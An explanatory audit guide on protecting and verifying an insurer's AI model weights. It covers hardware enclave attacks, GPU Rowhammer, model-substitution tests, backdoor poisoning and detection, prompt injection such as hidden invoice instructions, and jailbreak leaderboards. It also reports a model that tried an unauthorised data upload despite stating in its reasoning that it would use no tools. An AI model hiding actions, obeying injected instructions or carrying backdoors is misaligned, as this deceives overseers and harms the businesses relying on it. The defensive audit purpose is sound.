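| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

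The upper price for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), a vendor's blog post. The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail team has also published its design, so others don't have to work it out.

These attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can learn something from repeated values without knowing the key. This simpler encryption lets the processor protect far more memory than before. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing chips could change it.

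The stolen attestation keys matter most for model weights. Anyone with one can sign a report for an unprotected machine, and the insurer's key service would then send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers took keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They also ran GPU work outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's attestation, partly by presenting a report from a different computer. The auditor's test with another machine's GPU checks for the same weakness, but it can't rule out a forged report signed with a genuine key.

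Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues say that AMD takes the same position. Neither company promised protection against an attacker with tools and access to the motherboard, but a buyer who heard only that an enclave protects data "even from the cloud provider" could easily have missed this exception.

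The risk from these attacks depends on who can reach the machine. The KU Leuven team mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance, and warns that its attack leaves no trace. Guarded data centres make physical access harder, and Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to individual processors known to be in safe places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected machine is running in a known data centre. The insurer could start by listing its own processors' identities and having the key service refuse all others. The auditor would compare that list with the machines in the racks, and the maintenance visits with the door records. These checks can reveal an unexplained visit, but clean records don't prove that nobody touched the hardware.

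### Bit errors in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack that changes data in memory without physical access to the machine. A program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in a neighbouring row flip, even though the program has no permission to write there. The files on disk don't change, so their digests still match. In a common 2-byte format, flipping just the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.25 into 16,384.

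*GPUHammer* (2025) first showed this on NVIDIA GPUs. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card, the flips cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to gain access to all of the GPU's memory and copied a language model's weights from it. They also reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in a mathematical library. This left the weights intact, so even a digest of the weights in GPU memory would have missed the change.

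Error-correcting memory is the standard defence. On these cards it stores extra bits for each 16-byte block, which holds eight of the insurer's weights. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three may go undetected. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default on such cards. Error correction can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory.

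Error correction no longer looks sufficient. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with error correction off and found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two with three. With error correction on, an A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also took control of the machine. After the embargo ended on 25 August, NVIDIA still advised customers to turn error correction on, but as one of several measures. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) passes on the others, which include restricting the GPU's access to the computer's main memory, using data centre products where security matters more, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets.

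The auditor can export the error-correction setting and error counts for every GPU. A sudden rise in corrected errors could mean a failing chip or an attack, and someone should find out which. The auditor should also ask who else can run programs on the GPUs, because the attacker needs that access. The risk is small if the insurer's serving GPUs run only the claims model, but much larger if data scientists' notebooks share them at night. Data centre GPUs such as the H100 use another kind of memory, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated attack on it when they wrote about GPUBreach. However, NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be affected.

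### Current deployments and RAND's secure data centre

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing already run AI models in protected environments, mainly to hide users' requests from the operator. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that these environments can also protect weights, since a thief would have to break the same defences that guard the requests.

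Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two purposes separately in a joint white paper on confidential inference. Their design covers how a model enters the enclave and the environment where developers build the enclave's software, which an auditor might otherwise overlook. They describe using either an AI chip with its own enclave support or an ordinary chip connected to an enclave on the main processor. An auditor should find out which a company uses, because the protection of an ordinary chip depends much more on the systems around it.

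According to Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, a 2024 RAND report strongly recommended confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report, so its recommendation and the white paper aren't fully independent.

TEE.fail showed how much such systems can depend on the physical security of the building that houses them. Two of the applications it defeated, a notebook service and a front end for a language model, used an open-source toolkit from Phala Network. Many such deployments accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, so an attacker can supply their own.

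RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes a facility to protect trained models from the most capable states. Its system would consist of strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The designers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical parts behave as specified. Few people could enter, outside connections would be limited, and the software would stay fixed.

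This design addresses physical access to the hardware, where an ordinary enclave relies on trust. Fixed software would also make an audit easier, because the auditor could compare every attestation from the year with the same measurement. But a facility whose software can't readily change is poorly suited to a product that its owner updates every month, and RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

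RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Both statements can be right, because a building that only runs finished models is easier to secure than a company that also trains them. However, RAND's next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping, so no audit of a working facility yet supports the claim that such centres can be built today.

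### Whether the insurer needs an enclave

Enclaves on the insurer's two approved serving machines would protect only two of the 17 copies that the auditor found. The debugging copy on the workstation and the contractor's test server would remain as exposed as before. The insurer should make cheaper fixes first: delete the stray copies, stop saving decrypted files on the serving machines' disks and remove the accounts that nobody approved.

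At the earlier estimate of $7,500 a year in expected loss per identity, an enclave would probably cost more than it saves. Four identities can reach the weights only through the serving machines' memory, if none of them can also restore a backup. Three of the four are missing from the access policy, and removing their access costs almost nothing. Doing that first would cut the enclave's saving from roughly $30,000 a year to $7,500. Suppose the machines cost $150,000 a year and protection slows them by 3%, or $4,500. If maintaining the measurements, policies and firmware takes another $30,000 of staff time, the insurer would pay $34,500 a year to reduce expected loss by $7,500.

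If a theft would also expose customers' medical details, bringing the loss to $20 million, each identity would cost $50,000 a year, and an enclave would be worthwhile even for the one remaining administrator.

An enclave could also be worthwhile if the insurer moved the model to rented GPUs. The 18 identities on its access list don't include the provider's staff, whom the insurer can neither name nor remove. An enclave would protect the weights from a provider's administrator working remotely, but not reliably from a technician with an interposer. The insurer would therefore do better with a large provider that controls access to its buildings than with a cheap one that can't say where its machines are.

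## Adversarial and behavioural tests of whether outputs can be trusted

A model can pass the digest and enclave checks and still give answers that staff shouldn't rely on. The weights may contain a backdoor, or a claimant may have written a claim that misleads an unaltered model. These problems need separate tests, because testing with hostile claims won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, and a model without a backdoor can still be easy to fool.

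### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the auditor sends the model a fixed set of inputs and compares its answers with those of a trusted copy. The insurer could run 200 old claims through the model on the day of approval, store the answers with the manifest's digest, and repeat the test every night on both serving machines.

The test is more sensitive if it compares the model's scores as well as its final answers. Suppose the approved model gives a claim a 62% probability of being genuine, and the model in service gives it 55%. Both would answer "genuine", so comparing only the answers would miss the change.

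A digest is the better check for stored files, but known-answer tests can also reveal changes to weights in GPU memory. Bit flips as damaging as those in the GPUHammer attack would be obvious within a few claims. The backdoor for the repair garage would probably go unnoticed, as in the larger test on 5,000 claims.

An intruder who controls the serving software and knows the 200 claims could make it return the stored answers. To prevent this, the auditor can keep some test claims secret, add new ones each month, and get the expected answers from a trusted copy of the model on an isolated machine.

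### Why identical weights can give different answers

Language models usually choose each word fragment at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring fragment, so the same weights should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, though in practice the answers sometimes differ.

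Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The order of addition may change when a GPU is handling other requests at the same time, or when the model runs on a different type of chip. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

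The auditor should therefore run the test claims on the trusted copy several times first. If no more than three of the 200 answers differ between runs, ten differences on a serving machine need an explanation. Using the same type of GPU and sending one claim at a time reduce the variation.

According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, honest companies that host models for others choose their own temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add standing instructions, usually without documenting it. Two honest hosts can therefore produce noticeably different text from the same weights.

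### Comparing a hosted model with a reference copy

If the insurer paid a host to run its model, the auditor couldn't compute digests of the files in use. The host might compress the model to save money, or send some of the claims to a cheaper model. The auditor can look for either change by comparing the host's answers with those of a trusted copy.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both models and calculate a distance:

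distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the host's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

The best-performing version of the test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same fragment. Suppose answers within each group match in 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different groups match in 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6, whereas identical models would give about zero. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

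With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The differences included compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning used computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. This is encouraging for the insurer, because the extra training that planted the garage backdoor might have changed the model's wording on other claims enough for the test to detect, even if its decisions stayed the same. But Gao and colleagues tried this on only one model, with 8 billion weights, and a careful saboteur might change the outputs less.

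"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. At the 5% threshold used, the test would have raised one or two false alarms on average if all 31 services had matched Meta's weights, so chance can't explain most of the 11. The results don't show that the hosts were dishonest, since a wrongly implemented setting would also have produced a difference. The services may well have changed since then.

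API-TAIL is a more recent attempt to separate harmless settings from a substituted model. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. A local copy of the claimed model measures how surprising each answer is compared with what it would typically write.
3. The auditor adjusts the local model's temperature until these scores average about zero, which absorbs settings that affect all the answers alike.
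4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit, which comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The score for an answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where s is the surprise at each fragment (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero, and one from another model will often contain fragments that push the score up.

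Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When one request in ten went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was an older release of the same model served from its developer's own platform, but it detected that older release 69% of the time when another host served it. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a closely related model has not been substituted.

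In the same study, the test by Gao and colleagues and another older method detected none of the 10% substitutions in short answers. The new method's developers adapted the older tests themselves for that comparison, so independent confirmation would be useful. They separately analysed ten services that compressed the weights to about 4 bits, added their own instructions or ignored the temperature setting, so the 6.9% doesn't apply to those. If an unusual setting causes a false alarm, repeating the test will probably cause another, so it makes more sense to ask the host for its settings and add them to the legitimate configurations.

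The best method for an auditor depends partly on the access available:

| Method | From the hosted model | From the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Several answers per prompt | Several answers per prompt |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt | About 100 answers per prompt, with the model's scores |
| API-TAIL | One answer per prompt | The claimed model's weights |
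| KBF | Answers | Answers from the developer's official service |
| AgentProv | Choices of tool | Choices of tool by a trusted copy |

The requirements of the rank-based test come from *DiFR* (2025). *KBF* (2026) describes a test for resellers of closed models, whose weights the auditor can't obtain. It compares the two services' answers to questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an AI agent chooses, because small changes to a prompt rarely affect that choice. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tested, but an auditor also needs to know how often it raises an alarm when the two models are the same.

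A reseller could also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model can take on another model's identity from the earlier messages, which helps hide the switch. The auditor should therefore test long conversations as well as single prompts.

### How few examples can plant a backdoor

The security company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. According to its *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the backdoor worked in all 50 tests that contained the trigger, and the model chose the correct action in all 50 tests without it. The run took about two and a half hours, and the total cost was under $50.

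The fifty clean results show that a buyer running a similar test would have seen nothing wrong. The normal error rate could still be almost 6%, however, so the backdoor may have done some harm to ordinary work. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 were enough for the trigger to work 75–98% of the time, while normal accuracy stayed at 99–100%.

The backdoor in the altered 7-billion-parameter model contained only a web address from which to fetch its instructions. Whoever controlled that address could change what the backdoor did months later without changing the weights, so the files' digests would stay the same. Restricting the serving machine to approved addresses would block this kind of backdoor, but not one that makes the model approve a fraudulent claim.

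Anthropic's research, which needed 250 malicious documents, suggests that the number required hardly grows with model size. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 frontier models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. The insurer's 70-billion-weight model is larger than any in Anthropic's experiment, so applying the 250-document figure to it is an extrapolation. The number also depends on the task, since ProjectDiscovery needed 125 examples for its harder task.

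Such small numbers make poisoned data hard to find by sampling. Suppose the insurer's training set has 200,000 past claims and 250 are poisoned. A random sample of 300 would miss all of them 69% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to draw about 2,400 claims and then recognise a poisoned claim among them. A computer search of the whole set is more promising, and could, for example, list every garage for which staff marked all claims as genuine.

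### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Unlike a general-purpose developer, the insurer can guess who would benefit from a backdoor. The auditor could take 50 old claims that the model flags, insert the name of each of the 1,200 garages the insurer deals with, and count how many flags disappear for each garage. This takes 60,000 queries, equal to six days of normal work. A garage whose name removes 48 of the 50 flags needs investigating.

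The test fails if the backdoor activates only when several conditions hold at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe such backdoors, which are less likely to appear in testing. If the garage backdoor also required a specific car model out of 300, trying every pair of garage and car model on 50 claims would take 18 million queries, or almost five years at the insurer's normal rate.

The general context of a request, rather than a particular word, can trigger a backdoor. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same context-triggered backdoor in five open models. Such triggers are harder to train, but a search for suspicious phrases can't find them. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that future models could have secret loyalties and work for an attacker without a trigger.

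Other detectors examine the weights and the model's internal calculations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoors and presents them as groundwork for a practical scanner. Before relying on any scanner, an auditor needs to know its detection and false-alarm rates, ideally measured on models that weren't used to build it.

When backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that five in every 1,000 models have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of those but flags 5% of clean models. For every 1,000 models scanned, it would raise about 54 alarms, of which about 50 would be false. An alarm would therefore justify further investigation but not an accusation against the supplier. A clean scan would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 0.5% to about 0.05%, provided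 the 90% detection rate holds for the kind of backdoor in question.

| Test | Access needed | Backdoor it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing names in old claims | Queries | One with a trigger nobody tried |
| Statistical comparison | Answers from the suspect model and a trusted copy | One already in the trusted copy |
| Scan of the weights | Weight files and enough computing power to run the model | One unlike those the scanner was built to find |
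| Comparison of digests | Both sets of files | One already in the approved files |

Strange behaviour doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes an incident that the AI company Cohere published on 26 October. Someone asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule, and the model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address at Alibaba Cloud. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection. An auditor could report an unauthorised attempt to send data, but would need more evidence to say that somebody had planted the behaviour.

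### Evasion and prompt injection

In evasion, an attacker adjusts an input until the model misjudges it, without altering the model itself. For example, a fraudster might discover that an insurer's model rarely flags claims below $1,900 that include a police report number, and write all future claims that way.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, the attacker could add white text on a white background to an invoice, instructing the model to treat the claim as verified. The danger is greater if the model can take actions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "agent hijacking" for injections that make an AI agent take harmful actions.

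The security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports that 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the figure excludes hijacks that the user could have noticed.

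Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety on 1 December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it says it funds the public ones itself and controls the findings. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its model had the worst of these three results.

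A low success rate within 15 attacks may rise with more attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks would become about 14% within 100. The insurer also can't rely on its base model's score, because fine-tuning may have weakened the model's resistance to attack.

### Defences and what they guarantee

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand hostile inputs by including them in its training. The software searches for the change to each training example that causes the largest error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats the two steps many times. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights w that minimise

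average over examples of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

where x is the input, y is the correct answer, δ is a change and Δ is the set of changes the defender has decided to allow for. If the insurer's Δ covers misspellings and reworded sentences, the training may do nothing against hidden instructions in an invoice. The search can also miss the worst change within Δ. Training on hostile examples may lower accuracy on honest claims, and it produces new weights that the insurer has to approve and sign.

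Filters do not change the model's weights. An input filter checks a claim before the model reads it, and an output filter checks the answer before anything acts on it. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend layers such as filters, rate limits and human oversight because companies can update these layers faster than they can retrain a model. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. The failures may well be related, though, since text disguised in an unusual encoding could get past both filters for the same reason.

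Limiting what an answer can trigger works even when the other defences fail. If the insurer's model can only flag a claim or leave it unflagged, a successful injection produces one wrong label but can't make a payment or open a file. To test this, the auditor replaces the model in a test environment with a simple program that returns the worst answers they can think of, such as an order to pay $50,000 to a new account. If the payment system acts on any of them, the limit doesn't work. The test also covers backdoors, because it doesn't matter why the model gave a bad answer. To catch wrong labels, the insurer could also have staff check a random 2% of the claims the model didn't flag.

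Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer to a particular input. Suppose the insurer divides each claim into 25 fixed parts, has a separate classifier judge each part and follows the majority. If 19 classifiers vote "suspicious" and six vote "genuine", a fraudster who rewrites six parts can change at most six votes. At worst the result is 13 to 12, and the claim is still judged suspicious. In general, the answer cannot change as long as the number of rewritten parts is less than half the difference between the two vote counts.

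Randomised smoothing, a common method for images, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the majority answer has a share p of more than half, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the limit is 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spread a change of 0.64 equally across them would alter each by less than 0.2% of its range. The software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a stated level of confidence.

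These guarantees assume that the attacker stays within the limit and that the software follows the method exactly. They don't show that the original answer was right. They would help the insurer very little, because a fraudster writes the whole claim and can change all 25 parts. A classifier given only one part would also miss any fraud that is visible only across several parts.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

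In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI compared how well four leading models resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model help with requests it should refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that could be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. The harmful requests covered five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), and an attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

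| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, and all the costs apply to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools.

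The gap between the random and expert columns matters most for an auditor. With the same set of techniques, experts were about 12 times as successful as random search against Grok and about 26 times as successful against Gemini. An auditor who saw only the random results would have greatly underestimated what a skilled person could do. Random search was still good at showing where each model was weak, since the experts mostly succeeded in the same areas.

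Random testing found no universal jailbreak for two of the models in 1,000 trials, so the plausible rate is below 0.3%. If the search drew evenly from 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. Experts also found none, which is further evidence of the models' strength, but Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. They also wouldn't have counted an attack as universal if it worked on 70% of the requests in every area.

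Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports universal jailbreaks in every system tested, although the time needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models. These tests differed from FAR.AI's, but they are a good reason not to treat a zero in the table as proof that no jailbreak exists.

### Auditing a claim of robustness

Suppose a supplier offers the insurer an input filter and reports that it blocked all 300 randomly chosen attacks in a test. By the formula for clean samples, the success rate for attacks like those is probably below about 1%. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts instead of choosing attacks at random. If one wording in 2,000 gets through, 300 random trials will miss it 86% of the time, but a fraudster who learns from each rejection might find it in 40 attempts and then use it on every claim.

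The auditor first has to establish what the supplier tested. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco and found that the ranking changed when attackers could continue over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that these longer attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast, and roughly half as often with its reasoning mode on. Besides the model's name, a report should therefore include the manifest's digest, the filter's version, the standing instructions and every setting that the insurer will use.

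The supplier should also state what its testers knew and could access. Some testers can only send queries, while others know how the filter works or have the weights. The insurer's base model is public, so a fraudster can practise on a copy and then use the successful attacks against the insurer. In the Gray Swan competition, CAISI found that attacks that worked on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Attacks that have worked on a stronger model are therefore a good starting point for the auditor's own test.

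CAISI also advises that evaluations be adaptive. The insurer could give a skilled tester a full description of the filter, a test account and a week, and have her record every attempt. If she fails, the auditor can report how much effort the defences withstood, which is more informative than the 300 random trials.

Attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester tries ten attacks in each of 100 situations and 20 of the 1,000 succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%, but the share of situations in which at least one attack succeeds is 4% if all the successes occur in four situations and 20% if each occurs in a different one. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed about prompt injection and found that only Anthropic showed how success rose with repeated attempts, for example at 1, 10 and 100 tries. The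 auditor should ask for the same breakdown and read some of the attempts marked as failures, because the person or program that scored them may have been wrong.

A filter that rejects every claim would stop every attack, so the attack success rate alone does not show how a filter affects honest customers. At 10,000 claims a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of honest claims would send about 200 customers a day to a human handler. The supplier should therefore report the accuracy on honest claims with the filter on and off. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, similarly measures a system's safety before and during an attack and reports the difference.

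These results apply only to the version tested. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the ten universal jailbreaks that experts had found for biological threats stopped working, but the newer model had a similar or greater number in the other four areas. The insurer should repeat the tests after any change to the weights, the standing instructions, the filters or the tools the model can use. The tester should rerun the old attacks and also look for new ones, since a supplier can easily block the exact wordings in last year's report.

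## Planning the audit, protecting what auditors see and reporting findings

The insurer's two auditors who understand machine learning can't test every copy, account and log of every model each year, so they have to decide what to test first and what to leave out.

### Choosing what to audit by risk

Gomez and colleagues describe a method that internal auditors already use in other industries. The auditor lists the risks, scores each for likelihood and impact, considers how much existing controls reduce it, and spends the most time where the most risk remains. To make a risk testable, the auditor writes down the steps that would lead to it and looks for a control at each one. For example, an employee who wants to sell the insurer's weights has to find a copy, open it and get it out of the network unnoticed, so the auditor tests the inventory, the permissions and the monitoring.

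Gomez and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented risk register for a frontier developer:

| Risk | Rating | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising |
| The model helps someone develop weapons of mass destruction | 15 | Rising |
| A state steals the weights | 15 | Stable |
| Tests miss a dangerous capability | 10 | Rising |
| Staff misuse an unreleased model | 8 | Stable |

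If each rating is likelihood multiplied by impact, both scored from 1 to 5, as is common, 15 means 3 × 5. The board should see both scores, because a trivial fault that happens every week (5 × 1) gets the same rating as a ruinous theft that almost never happens (1 × 5). An untested control also shouldn't lower a rating. If the insurer rated theft as unlikely because its policy lets only 12 identities read the weights, the rating was too low, because 18 could actually read them.

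The sample audit plan that accompanies the register gives 100 days each to capability tests and safety filters, 80 days to incident response, and none to weight protection. The sample is only an extract, but if a real plan had that gap, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) would require the head of internal audit to tell the board why a high-risk area has no audit.

Gomez and colleagues also separate audits by level. A model-level audit tests how the model behaves, for example whether a hostile claim can mislead it. Its results go out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new methods, and it needs specialists, who are scarce. A system-level audit, which includes weight protection, stays current for longer because the controls around a model change more slowly. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and on what information. It is the cheapest, but it can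 find that committees are sound while missing failures in the technical controls.

One way they suggest to test governance is to look for a case in which the company's safety rules stopped or changed a decision. If the insurer's approver has accepted every release for three years, the auditor should ask what would have made her refuse one.

Auditors can start with the short checklist in the IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024), which they should adapt to their organisation. The IIA's *Assessing Model Risk Management* (2025), a companion to its practice guide *Auditing Model Risk Management, 2nd Edition* (2025), is a tool for auditing how a company manages the risk of errors in its models. The IIA describes the tool's list as neither mandatory nor complete. The checklist and the tool are both general, so auditors would probably still need criteria specific to weights.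 The audit committee can use a questionnaire from the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* to judge whether the plan covers AI adequately.

Auditors have less freedom with the IIA's Topical Requirements, which set a mandatory minimum for certain subjects. The first, on cybersecurity, took effect in February 2026, according to Durrant and Wright's *Embedding the IIA Topical Requirement on cyber security*. An auditor could therefore skip an item on the AI checklist for a good reason, but would have to check a cybersecurity audit of the weights against the requirement.

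### An order for the insurer's tests

Suppose the insurer's board approves 40 working days for the audit. The order matters because most of the tests use the results of earlier ones:

| Step | Work | What it needs first | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every copy | Nothing | 8 |
| 2 | Establish who and what can read or change the weights | The locations | 8 |
| 3 | Check the files and whether the serving system refuses altered ones | The locations and the list of who can change files | 5 |
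| 4 | Test the logs and stage a theft | The locations and the accounts that the logs should cover | 9 |
| 5 | Test the model's answers | The digests, which identify the version tested | 6 |
| 6 | Report and retest | The results | 4 |

The insurer's inventory listed nine of the 17 copies. If the auditor relied on it, every later test could find no problems while the other eight copies went unexamined.

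Before starting the inventory, the auditor should ask IT to stop deleting old logs, because the key service keeps its records for only 90 days. Otherwise, if the auditor reached the logs after eight weeks, 56 of the 90 days of records available at the start would be gone.

With only 20 days, the auditor could complete and report on the first two steps, and perhaps add the digest comparison, which takes only minutes of machine time. The auditor should not present this as a full audit, so the report to the board would have to list the untested areas.

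### A smaller audit for a customer of a hosted model

If the insurer replaced its own model with paid access to one that a developer hosts, it would have no weight files to hash and no serving machines to search. Theft of the weights would mainly harm the developer, but tampering could still distort the insurer's claims decisions.

The IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025), in force since 15 September 2026, sets the minimum for auditing how a company manages its suppliers. Wolters Kluwer (2026) notes that the requirement focuses on the highest-risk suppliers, which would very likely include one whose model assesses 10,000 claims a day.

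| Question | What the insurer can test | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the service in the insurer's name? | Its own accounts and stored credentials, including those of former staff | A list of active credentials |
| Which version assessed a claim? | Its own records, and a set of known claims | Notice of every version change |
| Who can read or alter the weights? | Nothing directly | An independent report on access and change controls |
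| What happens to the claims it sends? | The data it sends and its account settings | Evidence of storage limits and deletion |
| Would it hear about an incident? | Whether the emergency contact works | A deadline in the contract and past incident notices |

This might take 12 days instead of 40. If the developer fine-tuned a model on the insurer's claims, the scope would have to grow again, because private weights would then be on machines the insurer can't inspect.

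### Relying on a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and sometimes related subjects such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body issues a certificate when it finds that a company's policies, responsibilities and reviews meet the standard. The certificate contains no test results.

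The IIA lets internal auditors rely on other people's work if they document why, but they remain responsible for their own conclusions. Internal auditors should consider the other auditor's competence, methods and conflicts of interest. The developer normally pays for both documents, which is a reason to read them closely but not to dismiss them.

For weights, the main problem with a report is often its scope. The report may cover the service that customers use but leave out the training cluster where the developer keeps its checkpoints. It may also exclude the cloud company that houses the machines, in which case the insurer needs that company's report too. For an ISO certificate, the auditor should ask for the scope statement and the list of controls that the developer chose to apply.

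The report's period may not match the audit's either. If a Type 2 report ends on 31 March and the insurer's audit covers the calendar year, there is no independent evidence for April to December. Developers sometimes cover those months with a letter saying that nothing important has changed, but the letter is only management's own statement.

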